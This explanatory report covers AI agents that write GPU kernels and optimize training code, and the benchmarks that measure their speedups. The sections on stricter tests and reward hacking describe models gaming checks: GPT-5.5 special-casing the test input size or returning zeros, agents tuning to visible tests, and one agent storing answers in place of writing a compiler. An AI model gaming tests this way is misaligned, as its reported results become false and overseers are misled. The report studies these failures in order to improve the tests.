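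f = 0.375 / (1 − 1/s)

To raise throughput by 60%, a 17x speedup would have to apply to operations that took about 40% of the original running time. A 4x speedup would have to apply to 50% of it, and a 2x speedup to 75%. A 17x kernel for an operation that took 5% of the time would raise throughput by only about 5%. A 60% gain therefore requires either faster kernels for a few operations that take up much of the running time or moderate improvements across most of the model.

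That gain is far larger than the 1% Google reported for Gemini. A likely reason is that ads models contain many unusual operations that nobody had optimized by hand, whereas large language models spend most of their time on operations that experts have tuned for years.

Meta measured both figures itself and has not said which kernels produced the gains or how it ran the comparison. It says KernelEvolve optimizes code that serves trillions of requests a day, which indicates wide use but doesn't measure the savings. Each figure is for a single model, so the overall saving depends on that model's share of Meta's computing. If Andromeda took up 5% of Meta's inference computing, for example, the gain would free a little under 2% of the total.

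### Kernels in public serving software

Meta's production kernels run inside the company, so outsiders can't easily check what they save. Kernel-Smith, a system from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the Chinese GPU maker MetaX, has produced kernels for public projects. Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Kernel-Smith* that SGLang and LMDeploy, two widely used programs for serving language models, merged the system's code.

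For SGLang, the system combined several small steps into one Triton kernel, which prepares bookkeeping data that the attention operation needs before the model generates each token. The contribution included tests for different batch sizes, sequence lengths and settings. For LMDeploy, the new kernel chooses which experts in a mixture-of-experts model process each token.

| | SGLang | LMDeploy |
|---|---|---|
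| Speedup of the kernel alone | 4.78x | 1.36x |
| Model in the end-to-end test | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| End-to-end gain | Latency between 0.35% worse and 1.75% better | Throughput 1.85% to 3.00% higher |
| Share of the original time implied by the average or range | About 0.7% | About 7% to 11% |

The kernel with the smaller speedup gave the larger overall gain because it replaced more of the work. Across the 24 SGLang tests, latency fell by an average of about 0.5%, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have reduced it by only about 0.7%.

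An effect that small is hard to measure. With batches of 32, the new version was 0.35% slower for 64 tokens of input and output, but 1.75% faster for 128. The kernel's benefit is unlikely to change that much between such similar cases, so the extremes are probably noise. Still, 23 of the 24 tests showed an improvement, so a small average gain is believable.

The SGLang figures come from the proposal to merge the code, and the LMDeploy figures come from that project's release notes. Many of Kernel-Smith's developers work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops LMDeploy, so SGLang's acceptance of the code is better evidence that outsiders found it useful. In both cases, the end-to-end results are for one model on one type of GPU, the NVIDIA H200.

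Kernel-Smith also produced a 14.59x speedup for Engram, a memory component from a DeepSeek research project. Kernel-Smith's developers chose Engram partly because it was too new to appear in older benchmarks. DLBlas, a separate library, merged the resulting support for Engram. But the speedup is for the component alone, and the original was research code that nobody had optimized for production. The new version also stores some intermediate results at half precision.

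### Models trained to write kernels

KernelEvolve can use general-purpose language models, with documents and profiles supplying information they lack. Kernel-Smith instead trains its own model specifically to improve an existing kernel during an evolutionary search.

Du and colleagues collected 59,000 PyTorch modules from public code and had a stronger model search for faster implementations of them. They first trained their model on more than 200,000 successful steps from such searches, then used reinforcement learning, with each new kernel's speedup over the kernel it was modified from as the reward. Training on every step of a search worked badly because prompts from late in a search already contained excellent kernels, and the model learned to copy them instead of improving them. Training only on the steps with the best improvements worked better.

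In KernelBench tests that used the same search loop for every model, the trained model averaged a 3.70x speedup over PyTorch eager, compared with 3.33x for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude produced more correct kernels. Two other models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, have identical scores in all 12 columns of the results table, so at least one of their rows is probably a copying error.

*CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a different training method. Kevin-32B had learned from only 180 tasks, and its output deteriorated with long training. CUDA Agent addresses both problems:

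- A program generates training tasks across a wide range of difficulty, so the model can start with easy ones and move on to harder ones.
- The model works as an agent in a CUDA development environment, with written instructions ("skills") for the job.
- The reinforcement learning includes techniques to keep training stable over long sessions with many rounds of edits.

*CUDA Agent* reports kernels that are competitive with those from torch.compile, and often faster. Earlier trained models had generally failed to match that compiler. Du and colleagues, who work on a competing system, describe the gains as substantial at several levels of difficulty. The results are the developers' own and come from benchmark tasks, so they don't show a saving in a deployed model.

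In September 2026, the software company Databricks described its system for generating kernels in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*. The system uses AI agents to write and validate specialized kernels automatically, with the aim of making inference more efficient. This is the company's own account.

### How much people still contribute

Entrants in a contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, wrote kernels for NVIDIA's B200 GPU to compete with those in FlashInfer, an open-source library for language model inference. The contest had separate categories for fully automatic agents ("Full-Agent") and agents with human direction ("Agent-Assisted"), which made it easier to see how much of the work humans did.

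The contest covered five operations. One was a mixture-of-experts layer that uses 8-bit numbers. Two came from DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which an indexer selects the most relevant earlier tokens and attention then reads only those. The other two were the prefill and decode steps of gated delta networks, which replace attention over all earlier tokens with a running summary. Prefill processes the prompt, and decode generates the answer one token at a time.

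The Chinese technology company Baidu built both kinds of system. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, report these speedups over FlashInfer's kernels:

| Operation | Fully automatic | With expert direction | Advantage of expert direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 14.54x | 29.68x | 2.0x |
| Sparse attention indexer | 3.81x | 18.05x | 4.7x |
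| Gated delta network, prefill | 1.03x | 13.70x | 13.3x |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 0.27x | 1.62x | 6.1x |
| Gated delta network, decode | 0.83x | 1.12x | 1.35x |

The expert-directed kernels beat the automatic ones on all five, and two of the automatic kernels were slower than FlashInfer's. The speedups again depend on the baseline. The best prefill kernel was 13.70x faster than FlashInfer's, but about 21,000x faster than the plain PyTorch reference.

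In the expert-directed system, agents wrote the candidate kernels, interpreted profiles and suggested experiments. People built the testing system, chose reference code, wrote reusable instructions and decided which kernels to keep. When progress stalled, people switched between GPT and Claude models, tried another programming language or had several agents debate the problem. A candidate had to pass a short test on representative inputs and then improve the average time across the full set without causing errors.

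However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these human decisions. The automatic kernels came from a different search system, LoongFlow, rather than from the same agents working without experts, so some of the gap could come from the difference in software. Shui and colleagues also measured the speedups themselves, under conditions close to the contest's, so these are not official scores.

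Baidu also calculated its average speedups differently, dividing the average old time by the average new time, while the contest averages the speedups of individual test cases. If one case improves from 10 milliseconds to 5 and another from 1 to 0.1, the contest's method gives 6x and Baidu's gives about 2.2x. Baidu's method gives more weight to slow cases, which usually matter more for total running time.

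Another team's results seem to weaken the case for human direction. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, describe the entries of a University of Washington group that won three awards in a contest with 245 submissions. The group came first in the Full-Agent category for gated delta networks, second in the Agent-Assisted category for the same operations and third in the Full-Agent category for sparse attention. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 or Codex with GPT-5.5 wrote all the kernel code in the three entries, and nobody on the team edited it.

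Baidu mainly used the older models GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may need less help. But the rankings don't show that automatic agents have caught up with directed ones, because the two kinds of entry competed separately. The Washington team's Agent-Assisted entry shows that a person can contribute a lot without writing code. Similarly, KernelEvolve needs engineers to supply its hardware documents and goals, even if a language model writes every kernel.

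Kernels from the contest could enter real use quickly. *FlashInfer-Bench* describes the contest's testing framework, which can replace FlashInfer's kernels with the best submitted ones while a program is running. SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, can use these kernels without changing their own code. Faulty kernels could reach users just as easily, which makes the tests more important.

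Modular, an AI software company, reports that in a keynote at the conference, Mark Saroufim gave examples of beginners whose agents wrote kernels good enough to place near the top of competitive hackathons. He then showed agents cheating on benchmarks and producing optimizations that worked only on the test cases.

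## Stricter tests of AI-written kernels, 2025 and 2026

A reported speedup can be too high because of the kind of cheating Saroufim demonstrated, but also because a correct kernel was compared with a slow baseline or measured with a badly placed timer. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built tests that remove such errors, and others put AI-written kernels into complete models to see how much of the speedup remained. Most of the speedups shrank, and some turned out to be slowdowns.

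### How a measured speedup can exceed the real one

| Fault | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow baseline | The old code takes longer than it would in practice | Compare with the fastest of several well-configured baselines |
| Very small inputs | Starting the kernels takes longer than running them | Use input sizes from real models |
| Predictable inputs | A shortcut works on the test data but not in general | Test on hidden inputs with different values |
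| Skipped work | The kernel leaves out part of the computation | Compare the time with the hardware lower bound and measure how much of the output the kernel wrote |
| Lower precision | The kernel does cheaper arithmetic than the baseline | Use the same number format for both and a tolerance that scales with the answer |
| Faulty timing | The timer misses some of the work, or the chip's clock speed changes | Wait for all work to finish, fix the clock speed and repeat the timing in a fresh process |
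| Memory left over from the reference | The kernel returns an answer that PyTorch computed, as in Sakana's case | Run the new kernel first, or overwrite freed memory |

Changing the baseline can remove most of an AI-written kernel's measured speedup. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written kernels with both PyTorch eager and torch.compile. On Level 2 of KernelBench, 28.6% of GPT-5's kernels were correct and at least 1.2x faster than PyTorch eager, but only 3.6% were correct and that much faster than torch.compile.

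Small inputs matter because starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, however little work it does. Suppose PyTorch runs four kernels that each take 5 microseconds to start and 1 to run, or 24 in total. A single kernel that does the same work takes 5 + 4 = 9 microseconds, a speedup of 2.7x. If the inputs are a thousand times larger, the totals are 4,020 and 4,005 microseconds, which is almost no speedup.

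A tolerance can also be too loose for the task, as Sakana's revised paper pointed out. KernelBench accepts any output within a fixed distance of the right answer, 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that a kernel returning only zeros would pass 4 of the 60 tasks they examined. One of these tasks applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average correct output is about 0.0000025.

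Two kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments passed this task with wrong answers. One applied softmax separately to pieces of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its 1.741x speedup was plausible, and for two days the researchers considered it their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283x. The researchers now measure errors relative to the size of the correct answer. They also check how much of the output a kernel wrote and whether the result has the expected properties, such as softmax rows that add up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels.

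Kernels are hard to time because the CPU queues them for the GPU and carries on without waiting for them to finish. A timer that stops when the CPU is done measures only the queueing. A kernel can also send its work to a second queue that the timer doesn't cover. Changes in clock speed cause subtler errors. Agarwal and colleagues once used a timing loop that paused between runs, which let the GPU's clock slow down. The new timings made a real speedup look false, so they withdrew the claim.

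### Honest mismeasurement and reward hacking

Honest mismeasurement differs from reward hacking in that the kernel does all the required computation. The reported speedup is still wrong, usually because of a slow baseline, small inputs or bad timing. Using lower precision can fall into either category, depending on how exact the answer has to be.

Honest mistakes can also hide real speedups. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors in their 19 experiments, two of which had hidden genuine results. In one case, the old and new versions of a convolution received different random weights, so three correct kernels appeared to be wrong. The researchers caught four of the ten errors by running a hand-written kernel they knew was correct through the whole test.

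Some cases of reward hacking look like ordinary bugs. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that the start-up's AI agent wrote for AMD's MI300X GPU. The kernel combined a linear layer, dropout (which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training) and softmax, and appeared 104x faster than PyTorch.

The kernel specified 65,792 bytes of fast memory per block of threads, 256 more than the chip allows. The version of AMD's software that Wafer was using started the kernel anyway. The kernel read uninitialized memory, produced garbage and finished in 0.020 milliseconds. The garbage passed the correctness check because the correct outputs were around 0.00006 and the tolerance was 0.001.

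Wafer noticed the error only because the kernel was too fast. The layer's weights take up about 1.07 gigabytes, and reading them in 0.020 milliseconds would require about ten times the MI300X's memory bandwidth. The kernel still passed when Wafer reran its existing checks by hand. The company then added a check that runs a kernel several times on the same inputs and requires identical outputs, which this kernel could not produce. A newer version of AMD's software blocks the kernel from starting.

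Wafer calls the case reward hacking, but nothing in its account suggests that the agent was trying to fool the test. The extra 256 bytes came from two small arrays, which the agent may have forgotten to count. The evidence is one developer's account of one kernel, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. The new check would also pass a kernel that always returns zeros, and it might fail a correct kernel whose threads add numbers in a different order each time.

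*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of deliberate exploitation. KernelBench tests ReLU on random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns the input without doing any computation if the input is exactly the size used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and runs a proper ReLU kernel for any other size.

The program passed KernelBench's standard test with a speedup of 374x. On an H200, the GPU used in the experiment, just reading and writing a matrix of this size takes about 2.7 milliseconds, so the speedup could be real only if PyTorch took at least a second. To catch the program, a test has to keep the input size and change the values. Tests with other input sizes, like those in robust-kbench, would miss it because it works properly at those sizes.

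KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, which shows that they will all be positive. GPT-5.5 seems more likely to have exploited this than to have treated it as part of the task, because its code also has a working ReLU kernel for other sizes. A programmer who thought that all inputs were positive would have no reason to include one.

### KernelBench-Verified

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta and Stanford, changed KernelBench's tests in three ways:

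- They switched on TF32, the faster arithmetic for 32-bit numbers, in the PyTorch baseline. This takes one line of code and made PyTorch more than 1.5x faster on 24% of the tasks.
- They tested each kernel on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, the same numbers multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and the same numbers with the sign reversed.
- They recorded each kernel's peak memory use.

They also dropped three tasks whose correct answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 had noticed this and returned zeros, for speedups of up to 235x.

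Seven language models each wrote five kernels per task, and Zhang and colleagues counted the fastest correct one. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speedup of 1.43x under the standard test and 0.88x under the new one. No other model averaged above 0.80x. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, but its kernels for the remaining tasks were slow enough to pull its average below 1x.

The fairer baseline mattered most on Level 2, where matrix multiplications and convolutions take much of the time. It cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85x. On Level 1, the hidden inputs alone reduced the average from 1.37x to 1.17x, and adding the fairer baseline brought it down to 0.90x. Simple operations such as ReLU offer more shortcuts, and TF32 does not speed them up.

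The new baseline may instead be unfair to the AI-written kernels. On one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5's kernel uses cuBLAS for the matrix multiplication and fuses the four operations that follow. Its speedup was 0.21x, so it took almost five times as long as PyTorch. Yet Zhang and colleagues estimate that the multiplication takes about 0.8 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds, and a program that ran the same multiplication and fused the rest could hardly be that slow. The kernel's multiplication probably ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while the baseline's used TF32.

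Results with 16-bit numbers support this, because PyTorch uses the tensor cores for them without any special setting. The same fusion gave a speedup of 1.70x at 16 bits. Across Level 2, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x, and five of the seven models beat PyTorch. The average was 0.90x on Level 1 and 1.12x on Level 3. These figures are probably more relevant to AI companies than 0.88x, given the number formats most large models use. However, errors were more common at 16 bits. GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks, compared with 99% at 32 bits. The baseline was also PyTorch eager, and torch.compile would have done some of the same fusing automatically.

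An average speedup that includes only correct kernels can rise without any kernel becoming faster. When Zhang and colleagues made the tolerance ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's average on Level 1 rose from 0.90x to 1.25x because several slow kernels failed the stricter test and dropped out of the average.

### Memory use

Twenty-eight percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch. A server with less free memory can handle fewer requests at once, or may run out of memory.

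On Level 1, 82% of the tasks had a kernel that used less memory than PyTorch, usually because fusion removed intermediate results. On Level 3, which consists of complete models, the share was only 36%. In one of the worst cases, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a program that stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to save time later. The copies were unnecessary because cuBLAS already handles the original arrangement efficiently, and the program used 1.81 times as much memory and took almost four times as long.

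The best kernels saved both time and memory. GPT-5.5's kernel for GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, was 8.5x faster than PyTorch and used about half the memory. The PyTorch code ran seven small kernels in sequence, while the new kernel did all seven steps in a single pass. It gave correct answers on all four sets of inputs.

### What remained after the stricter tests

Zhang and colleagues also looked for cheating that the new tests had missed. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review the code of 453 kernels that had passed every test and beaten the baseline. Both models flagged six of them. The researchers judged two of these to be legitimate and four to be real hacks. When they regenerated those four kernels without the test inputs in the prompt, the hacks disappeared.

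Four out of 453 is a low estimate, because GPT-5.5 flagged another 34 kernels and Claude another 8. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of GPT-5.5's extra flags to arguable differences in unusual cases, but they describe Claude's eight as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance.

Some of the four look more like mistakes than exploits. A kernel by Kimi K2.6, for example, multiplied each row of a large matrix by one number when it should have multiplied each column. The task's only output is an average over about a billion random numbers, and that average hardly changes when rows and columns are mixed up.

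### Why the result doesn't refute kernel-writing agents

The experiment tested seven models on one type of GPU and covered only inference. The models had to write each kernel without seeing errors or timings. That is a serious handicap, since feedback had more than doubled DeepSeek-R1's successes in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues expect that letting the models revise their kernels would improve the results here too.

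According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology magazine, the study doesn't directly refute CUDA Agent, which reportedly beat torch.compile on 92 to 100% of the tasks at each level. But Zhang and colleagues did not retest CUDA Agent's kernels, so it is unclear how many would pass with the hidden inputs.

Revision also gives an agent more chances to find a flaw in the test. If it learns which hidden inputs its kernel failed, it can add a special case for them without fixing the underlying error. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, measured how often agents improve a visible score without any real gain. It tested three leading models in five agent configurations. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second, more realistic set.

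| Setting | Share of cases with gains only on the visible tests |
|---|---|
| KernelBench | 73.8% |
| ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm contest problems | 46.8% |
| After 10 steps of optimization | 26.4% |
| After 100 steps of optimization | 57.8% |

A kernel counts as a hack if it is tuned too closely to the visible tests, or perhaps if its apparent gain was only noise in the timings, so these rates do not measure deliberate cheating. The increase between 10 and 100 steps is more informative, because it suggests that long searches increasingly find improvements that don't carry over. Having the agents criticize their own work lowered the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it did not help consistently on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the results worse.

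In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 30 general programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but scores were lower on the hidden tests, and further search did not reliably close the gap. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests.

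### Kernels inside a serving system

A kernel can pass all these tests and still fail in a real system. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FASTKERNELS*, describe a benchmark that tests AI-written kernels both alone and inside complete models:

1. The software runs each model on real requests and records every call to every operation, including the sizes of its inputs.
2. It tests each new kernel alone at a selection of those sizes, using the kernel that production software ships as the baseline.
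3. It puts all of an agent's winning kernels into the complete model. The model then serves real requests with the usual batching and compilation and, where necessary, several GPUs.
4. It also runs the original model a second time to see how much the outputs vary by themselves. The new version has to stay close to that range.

The models run in FastKernels' own serving software. Oliaro and colleagues found it about as fast as production systems such as vLLM and SGLang for most types of model, and faster for a few.

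They tested five systems on 132 operations from 11 models, using NVIDIA's B200 GPU. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. KDA and AKO are systems behind winning entries in the MLSys contest. Dr. Kernel is the model that Liu and colleagues trained. These are the results when each agent optimized every operation separately:

| System | Speedup on single operations | Speedup on whole layers | Models that ran correctly with all winning kernels | Models that ran correctly after removal of faulty kernels | End-to-end speedup |
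|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93x | 0.97x | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98x |
| Claude Code | 1.81x | 4.74x | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09x |
| KDA | 1.64x | 3.05x | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13x |
| AKO | 1.84x | 6.48x | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15x |
| Codex | 1.62x | 2.92x | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96x |

The columns for single operations and layers show that agents with time to revise their code can beat strong baselines. Claude Code, KDA and AKO typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each operation. Zhang and colleagues' results for single attempts don't apply to these agents.

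But most of the gain disappeared in the complete models. The researchers tried 110 combinations of an agent's kernels with a model, counting a second round of kernels, and only 22 ran correctly without changes. Most of the removed kernels whose fault is known either conflicted with the compiler or crashed on input sizes that the isolated test had not used. Other sets ran but ruined the output, including one that made an image generator produce only texture.

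Kernels could also interfere with each other. When the researchers switched on an agent's kernels for single operations and its kernels for whole layers at the same time, 26 of the 71 winning layer kernels gave wrong results.

Even the kernels that worked had a small effect on whole models. The averages for operations and layers don't show this because they give each one equal weight, regardless of how much time it takes in a model. The largest gain was 2.2x, on the image-recognition model YOLOv10, where the new kernels took over most of the work. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

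The isolated tests also didn't predict which agent's kernels would work more often in full models. Claude Code did at least as well as KDA on operations and layers, but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only 6. KDA uses the same Claude model but adds planning and review steps, which evidently made its code more reliable.

### How much of a model's time new kernels can reach

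Agarwal and colleagues measured where seven workloads spend their time on A100 GPUs. They assumed that new kernels could not beat the library kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and convolution. That left the time spent on simpler operations, such as normalization, softmax and table lookups, as the share that new kernels could realistically reduce.

| Workload | Share within reach | Overall speedup if that share took no time |
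|---|---|---|
| Language model with 70 billion parameters, inference | 8.9% | 1.10x |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters, training | 16.1% | 1.19x |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters, inference | 16.8% | 1.20x |
| DLRM, a recommendation model, training | 41.9% | 1.72x |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier, inference | 46.1% | 1.86x |
| ResNet-50, training | 55.3% | 2.24x |
| DLRM, inference | 58.2% | 2.39x |

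The last column is an upper limit calculated from Amdahl's law. For a realistic estimate, Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new benchmark tasks based on recommendation models and gave them to GPT-5.6. It beat the best baseline on five of the 12, with a median speedup of 1.552x.

For DLRM inference, assume that the winning kernels cover 41.7% of the time within reach. The share of the total time that gets faster is then

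f = 0.582 × 0.417 ≈ 0.243

With s = 1.552, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − 0.243) + 0.243/1.552) ≈ 1.094

So inference takes about 8.6% less time, even though new kernels can reach more than half of the workload.

The weak point is the assumption about time, because 41.7% is a share of tasks, not of time. One kernel, which looks up table entries and adds them, takes 37.4% of DLRM's inference time. If GPT-5.6 can't improve that kernel, the same calculation for the rest gives a saving of only about 3%. If it makes that kernel 1.552x faster, the total saving is about 16%. Agarwal and colleagues do not say which applies.

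For the language models, the researchers' table of realistic savings gives 1.3 to 2.5%, based on the success rate and speedup from the recommendation tasks. The 37% success rate and 1.235x speedup they had measured on KernelBench give about 0.6 to 1.2%, which is closer to the 1% in their summary. These small savings are consistent with FastKernels' small changes for language models, and with Meta reporting a much larger gain for an ads model than Google did for Gemini.

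The share that AI systems could speed up may be larger than Agarwal and colleagues assume, since library kernels can sometimes be beaten. AlphaEvolve sped up an already optimized kernel for attention, one of the operations they ruled out. They also used only one type of GPU and one input size per workload.

### Stricter tests as training signals

Even if kernels from benchmarks save so little in language models, one argument for improving the benchmarks is that the same tests supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so a better test also produces a better model. Wafer makes a version of this argument, saying that each hack it catches makes the next one harder.

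Liu and colleagues tested part of the claim directly when they trained Dr. Kernel to write Triton kernels. Some of the model's programs defined a Triton kernel but never ran it, and also skipped the real computation. The researchers therefore recorded which kernels ran on the GPU and gave no reward to programs that ran none. They trained one version with this check and one without it, and graded both with the check. The version trained without it stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the other kept improving. In the final training of a larger model, the share of hacked kernels on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3%.

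This is good evidence, because the two versions differed only in the check. But even with the cheats removed, the model often replaced only a trivial step and left the rest to PyTorch, which Liu and colleagues call "lazy optimization". In one program, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time.

They responded by changing the reward for a correct kernel to

1 + speedup + share of GPU time spent in the new kernels

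The speedup adds at most 3 points to the score, which limits the effect of false timings. A trivial kernel with no speedup scores about 2.0, while a program that is 1.3x faster and spends 86% of its time in new kernels scores about 3.2. This scoring and a filter that discarded most of the trivial examples together substantially raised the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2x.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rewrite its own program 99 times, without retraining the underlying model, and kept a new version only if it did better on hidden tests. None of those tests involved kernels. When the researchers later gave the agent kernel tasks, its rate of reward hacking had fallen from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. The hidden tests may have caused the drop,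 but the experiment had no comparison in which agents were selected on visible scores. The rates also come from a single run.

It is more doubtful whether stricter rewards lead to savings in real systems. Dr. Kernel was trained with the hacking check and the improved reward, but its kernels made the models in FastKernels slightly slower on average. However, it is a small model, and its training tasks did not include production kernels as baselines.

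Oliaro and colleagues got better results by making the test more realistic while the agents were still writing their kernels. In the second round, each agent wrote its layer kernels on top of its own finished kernels for smaller operations, so it could see and fix conflicts. Across the five systems, the number of correct, faster layer kernels that worked in combination rose from 45 to 80. AKO's end-to-end speedup rose from 1.15x to 1.25x and Codex's from 0.96x to 1.10x, though KDA's overall score fell slightly.

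## Models optimizing whole training and serving programs, 2025 and 2026

The agents in these tests could replace a model's kernels but could not change the rest of the program. An agent that can rewrite a whole training program can also change the batch size, how the program loads data and how it updates the weights. In one test that allowed such changes, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached a speedup of about 52x, far above any production gain described so far. Much of that speedup was probably possible because the starting program was slow.

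### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test the company runs whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. A speedup counts only if the new code passes the same correctness checks as the original.

The last column of this table assumes that the original program takes an hour:

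| | Speedup | New running time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3x | 20 minutes |
| Skilled researcher, after four to eight hours of work | about 4x | 15 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 52x | 1 minute 9 seconds |

Opus 4 already removed two thirds of the running time, and Mythos Preview removed 98%. The speedup rises steeply as the remaining time approaches zero, but Mythos Preview's version could still complete about 17 times as many runs as Opus 4's in the same amount of time.

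Anthropic concludes that Claude has become superhuman at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment. But the human figure is only the time a skilled researcher would need to reach 4x, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how far that person would get in a week or a month. Anthropic also doesn't describe the correctness checks, and weak checks have inflated many of the speedups in earlier tests, so the exact multiple may be too high.

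### Why 52x does not carry over to a production run

Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup".

Suppose a small training program has four faults. It handles its examples one at a time, uses slower arithmetic than it needs to, launches thousands of tiny kernels, and recalculates values it could have stored. If fixing these faults speeds the program up by 4x, 3x, 2.2x and 2x in turn, the total speedup is 4 × 3 × 2.2 × 2, or about 53x. Engineers look for such faults before they run a program on thousands of chips, so a production program has few left.

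The hardware also limits the possible speedup. If a large training run already uses 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic rate, even perfect code could do the same calculation only 2.5x faster. A 52x speedup on the same chips and in the same number format is possible only if the original program used less than 2% of the peak rate. An agent would have to change the training recipe to require less arithmetic to go beyond this limit, and then show that the resulting model is as good.

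A large run also involves work that a small program may not have, such as exchanging data between thousands of chips and recovering when some of them fail. Success on the small program is weak evidence of how well Claude would speed up those parts. The 1% saving in Gemini's training, from a better rule for one kernel, is a better guide to how much a single improvement to a well-tuned program saves.

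Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative than any single speedup, because every model starts from the same code. The rise from 3x to 52x in 11 months is strong evidence that the models got better at this kind of work.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

People have also achieved large speedups on small training programs. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. The model has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. A run ends when the model's loss (its error in predicting the next piece of text) falls to 3.28 on text it wasn't trained on.

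Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants reduced the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3. They used lower-precision arithmetic, more efficient attention and a new method for adjusting the weights, called Muon. Developers have since found that Muon also helps train much larger models.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the history of records into a test for AI agents. In each of 19 tasks, an agent receives the program behind one record and has to match the next. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

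share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is 12 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 10, it has recovered half of the speedup.

The researchers tested four models from early 2025 with five ways of organizing the search. An agent could spend up to 20 hours running its programs, with a limit of one hour for each version. Some agents also received hints describing what the human participants had changed, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a plain description or a short paper. This table gives each model's average over the 19 tasks with its best search method:

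| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Short paper | All three hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 43% | 26% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 34% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 19% | 24% | 26% |

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. So the agents had trouble both finding improvements and implementing ones already explained to them. One record relied on FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that was possibly too new to appear in the models' training data. Adding an explanation of the tool with examples made the results slightly worse.

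With a single hint, writing many independent versions generally worked at least as well as building on earlier attempts. Gideoni and colleagues found a similar result on mathematical problems. However, the best overall score came from a branching search.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an agent could build on its own work. They gave o3-mini all three hints, but after the first task it had to continue from its own program instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it had started the second task from the human program, it had recovered about 60% of the speedup. The drop may have occurred because the hints described changes to the human program, which the agent's version no longer resembled.

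These scores are too old to describe the agents of 2026, and a newer model could also score higher only because the published records are in its training data. The benchmark is more useful as a contrast with Anthropic's task. The speedrun went from 45 minutes to under 3 in 20 steps, each removing about 13% of the remaining time on average. An agent that starts from a recent record has to improve a program that many people have already worked on.

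### Karpathy's autoresearch experiment

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an agent look for training improvements that nobody had found yet. He had already spent a lot of time hand-tuning nanochat, his project for training a small language model at low cost. In March 2026 he published autoresearch, in which an agent changes the training program, trains a model for five minutes and checks its loss on separate text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change.

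A person writes the instructions and the agent edits a single file of about 630 lines, according to Garry's List. The agent can't change the file that prepares the data, which rules out some easy ways of cheating.

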